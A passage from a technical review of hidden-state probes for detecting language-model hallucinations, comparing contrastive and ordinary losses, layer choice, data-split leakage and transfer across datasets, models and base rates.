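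Researchers usually apply this loss to the output of a learned projection, a small network that maps the hidden state to fewer dimensions. The language model is frozen, so the projection provides the weights to train. Cosines between raw hidden states would also mostly reflect topic and wording, because the mean-shift direction accounts for so little of the variance. Training the projection can discard information that doesn't help separate the classes, and comparing its smaller outputs within a large batch takes less compute. Few dimensions are enough because, with two classes, the loss is lowest when all correct answers map to one point and all hallucinated answers map to the opposite point.

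A narrow projection can still overfit, because mapping 4,096 entries to 128 takes 524,288 weights, compared with 4,097 for a logistic probe on the full state.

The contrastive loss only trains the projection to position examples relative to each other, so a detector still needs a classifier to label them. The usual method is to freeze the projection, then train a logistic regression or small network on its outputs with log loss. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a similar two-stage method, with a separate text encoder in place of a language model's hidden states. The encoder learns to place paraphrases of the same document and claim close together, and claims about the same document with opposite labels far apart. These pairs discourage the encoder from relying on the document's topic.

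### Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics

A different loss appears in *Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Mir, 2025), whose main title, *The Geometry of Truth*, is the same as Marks and Tegmark's. The method averages GPT-2's hidden states over tokens at every layer. A separate sentence encoder also turns the text into a vector, and two small networks project both vectors to 256 dimensions. If s is the cosine between the projections, the loss is

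- (1 − s)² for a factual text
- max(0, s + 0.3)² for a hallucinated one

A cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the text is factual and 1.21 if it is hallucinated. The loss for a hallucinated text is zero when its cosine is −0.3 or lower. A logistic regression then classifies each text from its cosines at all layers and from how its projection moves between layers.

The sentence encoder's vector, which Mir calls the ground truth, is an embedding of the text being judged. For example, the method compares the false statement "Water boils at 150°C at sea level" with an embedding of itself, which contains no independent evidence about boiling water. The two projections learn from the labels which texts should match their own embeddings and which shouldn't, so the method is a supervised classifier.

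The reported AUROC is 0.959, on a mixture of TruthfulQA answers and simple invented pairs, with 800 texts for training and 200 for validation. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- The paper attributes the final scores to all 1,000 texts, which would include the training examples. It also gives a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73 at the end of training, well below the final F1 of 0.92.
- The description of the method specifies 256 dimensions and a margin of 0.3, while the training details specify 512 and 0.2.
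- One table gives factual texts an average cosine of 0.598 across layers, but a plot's caption puts them near −0.15 in the middle layers.

In the paper's ablation, using only the last layer lowers AUROC to 0.846, and removing the projection lowers it to 0.812. If the scores are sound, the first result supports using more than the last layer. Removing the projection also removes the loss, the reduction in width and the comparison with the sentence encoder, so the second drop could come from losing any of these.

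### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, read the last layer but change an earlier one to make it more readable. After the model has finished its answer, they run the text through it again and add a learned vector v to every token's hidden state at one layer:

h ← h + 5·v

The remaining layers run as usual. The detector takes the last token's final hidden state, rescales it to length 1 as r, and compares it with two unit vectors, or prototypes, for truthful and hallucinated answers:

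p(truthful) = exp(10·μ_t·r) / (exp(10·μ_t·r) + exp(10·μ_h·r))

Training minimizes log loss on this probability. The formula resembles the supervised contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.1, but it compares each answer with class prototypes instead of other answers. The probability simplifies to sigmoid(10·(μ_t − μ_h)·r), which is a logistic probe on the rescaled state. The vector v is new, and it works only because the later layers are nonlinear. If they were linear, v would shift every answer's final state by the same amount and leave the distances between answers unchanged.

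The first round of training uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset. The method then predicts labels for unlabelled answers, keeping the same proportion of hallucinations as in the labelled set, and trains again with the 128 most confident predictions. Park and colleagues also used 100 validation questions to choose the layer and other settings, so the method needs more labels than the headline figure of 32. They chose layers 4 to 9 for Llama-3.1-8B and layers 4 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

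These are their AUROCs on generated answers:

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, separator vector, 32 or 64 labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Llama, separator vector, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| Llama, SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Qwen, separator vector, 32 or 64 labels | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.738 |
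| Qwen, separator vector, all labels | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.762 |
| Qwen, SAPLMA, all labels | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.679 |

With few labels, the separator vector beats a fully supervised SAPLMA in seven of eight combinations, but SAPLMA may be a weak baseline. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.033 below strongly regularized logistic regression on the oracle layer, although part of that gap may come from the choice of layer. The separator vector was not compared with such a regression. The TruthfulQA test set also has only about 200 answers, so an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of nearly 0.03.

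In an ablation without the vector, the prototypes alone scored 0.508 to 0.541 on Llama, barely better than guessing. This may be because the prototypes were still nearly random, rather than because the vector is essential. They start as random vectors, and each update moves them only 1% of the way towards their class average. The labelled set fits in one batch, so 20 passes mean 20 updates, after which about 82% of the random starting point remains. The unmodified model's hidden states do contain a readable signal, since SAPLMA scored 0.782 using them.

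A more useful comparison keeps the training procedure but replaces the vector with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. With Llama, LoRA scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA, close to the vector's 0.842 and 0.840, although LoRA has 3.4 million trainable parameters and the vector has 4,096.

Lee and colleagues re-tested the method with its official code and obtained much lower scores of 0.812 on TruthfulQA, 0.677 on HaluEval and 0.642 on FaithDial, an average of 0.710. Their ordinary last-layer probe averaged 0.918. As with CLAP and the ICR Probe, they ran the separator vector outside its intended setting, on supplied texts instead of generated answers. They also had to adapt its label guessing for two of the datasets. The last-layer probe learned from thousands of labels, while the separator vector is designed for a few dozen. A fair test would give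 both methods the same 150 or so labels, including those used for validation.

### PALE

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines matched pairs with a contrastive score. Its method, PALE, prompts a strong language model (Claude in the main experiments) to write one truthful and one hallucinated answer to each training question, then filters out poor examples. Each answer's label comes from its prompt, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong.

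PALE computes the mean and covariance of each group's hidden states, keeping only the five directions along which that group varies most. For a new answer, the score is

(Mahalanobis distance to hallucinated answers) − (Mahalanobis distance to truthful answers)

An answer at a distance of 4 from the hallucinated group and 1 from the truthful group scores 3, so a high score should mean that the answer is probably true. High scores are described in the paper as a sign of hallucination, which is presumably an error in the write-up. If the code made the same error, an AUROC of 0.8 would become 0.2.

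If the two groups have the same covariance and the distances are squared, the terms in h² cancel and the score becomes Fisher's discriminant. Separate covariances allow a curved boundary. Keeping only five directions per group carries the same risk as PCA, because a mean shift perpendicular to all ten directions has no effect on the score.

With a Llama model, PALE's AUROC on generated answers was 0.732 on TruthfulQA, 0.802 on TriviaQA, 0.579 on CoQA and 0.853 on TyDiQA. The CoQA result is well below perplexity's 0.698. Performance on Llama rose until about layer 11 and then declined. With Qwen2.5-7B, PALE's AUROC was between 0.728 and 0.837.

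PALE's reported lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA, 0.732 to 0.702, is doubtful. Li and colleagues call the model LLaMA-3.1-7B, a size that doesn't exist, and cite the Llama 2 paper. Their TruthfulQA scores for eight other baselines are within 0.014 of the Llama-2-7B-chat scores that Park and colleagues copied from the HaloScope paper. HaloScope scored 0.786 in that paper, so if Li and colleagues used the same model, PALE did worse than HaloScope's published result.

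Li and colleagues also compare the contrastive score with a classifier trained directly on the hidden states, and the score does better on all four datasets. They argue that neural-network classifiers overfit this kind of data. Stronger regularization might reduce the overfitting too, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence for the score itself.

### Contrastive loss against ordinary loss

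The main methods differ in almost everything that could affect detection. The AUROCs below come from different models and test sets, so they don't rank the methods:

| Method | Layer | Width | Correctness labels | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-Consistent Search | last by default | full state | none | 0.664 (Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues' test) |
| Separator vector | changes layer 9, reads the last | full state | 32, plus validation | 0.842 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
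| PALE | best near layer 11 | 5 directions per class | supplied by prompts | 0.732 (Llama) |
| Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics | all | 256 or 512 | 800 | 0.959 (GPT-2, mixed with invented pairs) |

*Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the supervised contrastive loss. The study sorted statements into four classes, from hallucinated to fully sourced, using sentence embeddings from BERT, an older text encoder. It compared classifiers on the original 768-dimensional embeddings with classifiers on a 128-dimensional projection trained with the loss.

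The projection raised a small neural network's average recall per class on the validation set from 0.226 to 0.359. Guessing would give 0.25, so the network had learned essentially nothing without the projection, and almost any working alternative would have looked like an improvement. The stronger classifier, a graph attention network, links statements that have similar embeddings and combines their information. With the projection, its recall on the validation set rose from 0.497 to 0.531, while its precision fell from 0.572 to 0.544. Its recall on the training set rose from 0.507 to 0.824, so most of that gain was overfitting.

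The projection also added two layers and 1,000 passes of training, so even the small validation gain can't be attributed to the contrastive loss. The embeddings came from BERT, not from the hidden states of the model that wrote the statements.

None of these studies changes only the loss while keeping the layer and width fixed, so they do not isolate the contribution of contrastive training to detecting hallucinations from hidden states.

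Contrastive loss may add little over log loss when labels are plentiful. With two classes, both reward separating the classes, and in the paired-example setting Lee and colleagues found that a more flexible classifier did no better than logistic regression. The choice of pairs may matter more. Log loss treats each answer separately, while a contrastive loss can push apart a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which might reduce the detector's reliance on topic.

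A direct comparison of the two losses would train two identical 128-dimensional projections on hidden states from the same layer, for the same length of time. One would use log loss, and the other would use the contrastive loss followed by a logistic regression, with regularization tuned separately for each. A third version would restrict the contrastive pairs to answers to the same question, to measure the effect of the pairing.

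## Tests on new questions, new datasets and free generation

Most of the comparisons so far train and test a detector on a single dataset, and many use texts supplied with the dataset. A deployed detector faces new questions, unfamiliar kinds of text and answers that a model has written itself. Any of these changes can lower its score, possibly more at some layers than at others.

### Several answers to the same question

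Free-generation studies often sample ten answers to each question. If researchers split these answers at random, most questions will have answers in both the training and test sets. A detector can then learn which questions the model usually gets wrong and flag the test answers to those questions regardless of their content. Sampled answers can also differ by only a word or two, so the test set may contain near-copies of training examples.

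The LOTUS experiments in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* show how common this overlap is. If each answer has a 75% chance of going into the training set, a question with ten answers avoids the overlap only when all ten land on the same side. The probability of overlap is therefore

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

Between 92.6% and 95.7% of the questions that the model could answer appeared in both the training and test sets. Putting all answers to a question in the same set removes this overlap. Doing so barely changes the size of either set, so readers can't tell from the sample counts which split a paper used.

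Sharma and colleagues ran each detector with both splits, using the same answers and labels. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Detector and split | NQ Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, by answer | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| HARP, by question | 0.677 | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.799 |
| ACT-ViT, by answer | 0.829 | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| ACT-ViT, by question | 0.791 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.828 |
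| LOTUS, by answer | 0.911 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| LOTUS, by question | 0.793 | 0.878 | 0.917 | 0.879 |

Splitting by question lowers AUROC by 0.080 for HARP, 0.064 for LOTUS and 0.030 for ACT-ViT, averaged over this model and Llama-3.1-8B. These drops are larger than most of the gaps between layers in earlier sections. The split can also reverse the ranking of detectors. On TyDiQA, HARP beats ACT-ViT with both models when answers are split at random, but loses to it with both when the split is by question.

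HARP's released code splits the data by answer, so answers to the same question can appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap raises HARP's published scores and inflates its margins over the six label-free methods it is compared with, which can't benefit from the overlap. HARP still reaches 0.888 on new TriviaQA questions, so the last layer keeps a lot of information about errors.

Middle layers still beat the last layer on new questions. Sharma and colleagues kept each question's answers together in their single-layer tests on Qwen, so the test questions were new, and the last layer scored 0.04 to 0.05 below layer 17. This is the most useful layer comparison for a developer because it tests new questions with answers that the model wrote itself. Layer 17 was chosen after the scores were known, but layers 15 to 19 all score within 0.012 of it, so that choice explains little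 of the gap.

The paired-example results are less certain on this point. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so Lee and colleagues' 4,135 examples average about five per question. They balanced the classes across their five folds but don't mention keeping each question's examples in the same fold. If they assigned examples at random, nearly every test example would share its question with a training example. This could raise the scores at every layer, and it might change the gap between layers if some encode the question more clearly than others.

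### Spotting hard questions

A detector can also get a higher AUROC by recognizing that a new question is hard, for example because it concerns an obscure person. Ordinary AUROC pools all the answers, so it compares wrong answers to one question with correct answers to another.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one correctly once. A detector gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.2 and every answer to the hard question a score of 0.8. There are 100 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer:

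- In 81 pairs, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the correct one to the easy question. The detector ranks all of these correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie and count as half.
- In one pair, the wrong answer is to the easy question and the correct one to the hard question. The detector ranks it backwards.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the detector can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The within-question AUROC is 0.50 because it uses only the 18 pairs of answers to the same question. A probe on the last prompt token always has a within-question AUROC of 0.50.

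Sharma and colleagues measured both on new questions:

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within | TyDiQA, pooled | TyDiQA, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ACT-ViT | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.805 |
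| Llama-3.1-8B, LOTUS | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector scores lower within questions, and HARP's score drops the most. On TyDiQA, the two measures are close. Each TyDiQA question comes with a passage containing the answer, which may make the questions more equal in difficulty.

HARP's published TruthfulQA score with Qwen was 0.881. Sharma and colleagues ran the released code on their own answers and got 0.852. The score fell to 0.775 when they split the data by question. Within questions it was 0.678, so HARP is much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question than its published score suggests.

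The within-question figures are noisier, because they use only questions with both correct and wrong answers. HARP's 0.678 with Llama has a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five splits. The measure also gives more weight to questions with a more even mix of correct and wrong answers. A question with five of each contributes 25 correct-wrong pairs, while one with nine correct answers and one wrong answer contributes nine.

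The pooled score is useful when a system has one answer and must decide whether to show it, because knowing that the question is hard helps with that decision. If the system has to choose the best of ten answers, only the within-question score matters. On TruthfulQA, LOTUS, which reads middle layers, beats HARP, which reads the last layer, by more in within-question scores than in pooled scores. However, the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gap to the choice of layer. Sharma and colleagues report no within-question scores for single layers.

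Pooling has a similar effect when a dataset mixes generators or tasks. In RAGTruth, hallucination rates range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a probe would benefit from just recognizing the generator's style. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe has an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled test set, compared with averages of 0.857 across the six separate generators and 0.859 across the three separate tasks.

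### Length and wording

Length is the easiest surface cue to check. In Lee and colleagues' data, length alone reaches an AUROC of at most 0.61, and removing the part of the signal that length predicts changes their probe's AUROC by at most 0.003.

Length predicts hallucination better in RAGTruth, with an overall AUROC of 0.664. It is nearly useless for summaries (0.515) and for text generated from data records (0.482), but more useful for question answering (0.712). When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance.

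Wording is harder to rule out. A classifier on the input embeddings, which reflect only the choice of tokens, serves as a control in Sharma and colleagues' single-layer tests:

| What the classifier reads | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.823 | 0.765 |
| First layer | 0.839 | 0.775 |
| Layer 17 | 0.875 | 0.882 |
| Last layer | 0.834 | 0.833 |

The embeddings achieve 86% of layer 17's improvement over chance on TruthfulQA and 69% on TyDiQA. TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so correct answers may often contain a denial, which a probe could detect from word choice alone. A high AUROC on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects what the model knows, and TyDiQA is the better of the two datasets for comparing layers.

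Some of Aiersilan's results on quantized models also point to surface cues. One simple detector in the study measures the entropy of the last token's attention, which is how widely that attention spreads over the preceding text. In the first layer, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on the question-answering part of HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But the first layer works directly on the input embeddings, so it is unlikely to represent whether the answer is true. Text length could be a simpler explanation, because the maximum entropy over n tokens is log n, and the study does not control for length. On the other three datasets, the best of three layers reached only 0.489 to 0.774.

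Aiersilan's ratio of the distance between the group averages to the spread within the groups is a similar reason for caution. It was highest at the input embeddings in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. These tests read only the last token, whose embedding contains nothing about the rest of the answer, so the ratio there can reflect only which words or punctuation marks end the true and false texts. Aiersilan also attributes the high ratio to the tokens themselves. The probe's score at the embeddings would be a more direct control, but the study plots it without listing the number.

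### From one dataset to another

Surface cues often differ between datasets, so a probe that depends on them should transfer badly. Two 2025 studies report such failures. According to Lee and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues, found that detectors based on hidden states don't generalize to other datasets without further training. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. Sharma and colleagues cite it as evidence that detectors learn shortcuts specific to a question or dataset.

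Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest why. They computed a mean-shift direction for each of their three datasets, and the average cosine between pairs of these directions was only 0.12. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are related, but only weakly. Suppose the two groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart along their own dataset's direction, which is close to the average in these data. If the states vary equally along both directions, another dataset's direction with a cosine of 0.12 separates the groups by only 0.18 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, AUROC falls from about 0.86 to 0.55.

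Training on some examples from the new dataset only partly restores performance. With 500 target examples, Mistral-7B probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues call this rapid recovery, although 0.703 is less than half as far above chance as 0.931. They also did not compare these probes with one trained from scratch on the same 500 examples, which might do better.

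They argue that the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine of 0.85 between the halves' directions. This shows that the direction is stable across topics, but it doesn't favor their explanation over the alternative that each dataset has its own artifacts. Both halves share a format and a way of writing false answers, so an artifact of either would also produce a high cosine. The least similar directions came from HaluEval and FaithDial, even though both datasets consist of dialogue.

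The evidence from DRIFT is unclear. Lee and colleagues say that Bhatnagar and colleagues built a detector that generalizes across datasets when a model writes its own answers. They suggest that such a detector could work by weighting many directions differently, even when the mean shifts are nearly perpendicular. But elsewhere in the paper, they cite DRIFT, along with Orgad and colleagues, as documenting a similar failure to generalize.

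Rathmayr and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the task. They trained probes only on RAGTruth and tested them on 30,000 examples from HaluEval. The ranges cover their four observer models:

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |

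The poor result on dialogue is unsurprising, since RAGTruth contains none. The drop on summarization is more worrying because the probes had been trained on summaries.

The good result on question answering may partly reflect a surface cue such as length. Aiersilan's first-layer attention score also did very well on HaluEval's question-answering examples, and length is a useful cue in RAGTruth's. A probe that partly learned a surface cue from RAGTruth could therefore do well on HaluEval if that cue were related to hallucination in the same way there. Repeating the length control on HaluEval would help test this.

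The kind of label also matters. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on up to 428,619 question-answering examples without source passages, labelled by their word overlap with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, far below the 0.879 to 0.894 of probes trained on 15,090 responses labelled by people. The two sets of probes also differed in width, layer and numerical precision. The gap narrows to between 0.080 and 0.208 when the comparison is with uncompressed RAGTruth probes. Even so, a few thousand examples labelled by people are probably more useful than hundreds of thousands labelled by word overlap.

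### From one model to another

Detection performance drops far less on a new generator than on a new dataset, at least when a separate observer reads the text. Rathmayr and colleagues removed each of the six generators from training in turn and tested on its responses to passages that were also absent from training. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 across generators. All six generators date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover the subtler errors that newer models may make.

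Transferring a detector to a different model's hidden states is harder. With LOTUS's linear map between models, a detector trained on Llama scored 0.829 on Qwen's TruthfulQA answers, compared with 0.878 for one trained on Qwen. When comparing answers to the same question, the Llama detector scored 0.782 and the Qwen detector 0.821, so the map preserves more than information about question difficulty.

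Even loading the same model at a different numerical precision can make detection worse. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained at one precision and tested at another, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Aiersilan's probes work well on 4-bit models, but they were also trained on hidden states from 4-bit models.

### From supplied texts to the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether their paired-example results carry over to free generation. They applied the mean-shift direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, of which 370 were hallucinated. AUROC was 0.477. The standard error at chance is about 0.02 at this sample size, so the direction was no better than guessing. The cosine between this direction and the mean-shift direction computed from the generated answers was −0.095.

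They compare the 0.477 with an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied answers, which exaggerates the drop. The 0.943 appears to come from logistic regression on the full hidden state at the best layer, while the 0.477 comes from the mean shift alone. The mean shift alone reached 0.815 on supplied answers with the base version of the same model. The pilot therefore shows that the AUROC for a single direction falls from roughly 0.8 to chance, but it doesn't show how well the full probe would transfer.

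Sharma and colleagues used the same model and dataset, and their single-layer probes reached about 0.88 after training on generated answers. The failure therefore also doesn't mean that generated answers are hard to judge. A developer who wants to check a model's own answers should train on such answers, even though supplied pairs are easier to collect.

### Layers and compression under a shift

None of these transfer experiments compares middle layers with last layers across datasets, or compressed probes with full ones. Lee and colleagues transferred only probes on the oracle layer, and Rathmayr and colleagues transferred only their compressed middle-layer probes.

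The closest evidence comes from tests with smaller differences between training and test data. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, the middle layer beat the last by 6.5 points on a topic absent from training, but not on sentences the model had written. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements worked well on negated ones only in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues' detector, which reduces the hidden state to two numbers, came within a point of a probe that used the full hidden state on new topics.

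These results modestly favour middle layers when the topic or grammar changes. They provide little evidence about moving from question answering to dialogue, where the choice of layer could matter more or not at all. Compression could improve detection on a new dataset by discarding cues that work only in the training dataset, or worsen it by discarding directions that matter only in the new one.

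To improve transfer between datasets, Lee and colleagues trained a network to find features that predict hallucination without revealing which dataset a text came from. Its AUROC within a dataset was 0.795, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression. They report no transfer score, so it is unclear whether better transfer made up for this loss.

### Larger models

Lee and colleagues' paired-example tests on 25 models also show how detection changes with size. These are the AUROCs at the oracle layer for two families of instruction-tuned models:

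| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

Detection generally improves with model size, most clearly on TruthfulQA. HaluEval scores fall slightly from Qwen's 14B to its 32B model and from Llama's 8B to its 70B model, although Lee and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. They give no last-layer scores for the larger models, so the results don't show whether the middle layer's advantage changes with size.

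All the models read the same texts, and a larger one probably knows more of the relevant facts. In free generation, a larger model also makes different mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect. The paired-example trend therefore doesn't show how well a probe would monitor a large model's own answers. Rathmayr and colleagues found a weaker effect of size when the observer reads another model's responses, with AUROC rising only from 0.879 at 3 billion parameters to 0.894 at 14 billion.

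Lee and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold above 400 billion parameters. Long reasoning is another gap, because Sharma and colleagues capped answers at 64 tokens and the longest input in Rathmayr and colleagues' test set filled about two thirds of a 4,096-token limit. A reasoning model can write far more than that, and may make and correct several errors before its final answer.

### When hallucinations are rare

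A better generator makes fewer errors, which makes each alarm less reliable. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. The results for 1,000 answers depend on how many are hallucinated:

| Hallucinated answers | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 245 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The detector separates the two groups equally well in both cases, so its AUROC is the same. But with 100 hallucinations, nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

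Rathmayr and colleagues saw a drop of this size. Their best probe has an F1 of 0.763 on the whole RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of responses contain a hallucination, but only about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where 9.3% and 10.2% do. The lower rate explains only part of the drop, since AUROC is also lower for these two generators, at 0.811 and 0.824. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because only 42 of its 450 test responses contain hallucinations.

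The threshold explains part of the problem. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe to give both classes equal total weight, as if half of all responses were hallucinated. If its probabilities are accurate under that assumption, then when only 10% of responses are hallucinated, a response that scores 0.5 has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, and a response would need to score 0.9 to have a 50% chance. Developers should therefore set the threshold using labelled examples from their own system. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's, with the threshold unchanged, raises F1 for these two generators to between 0.563 and 0.579.
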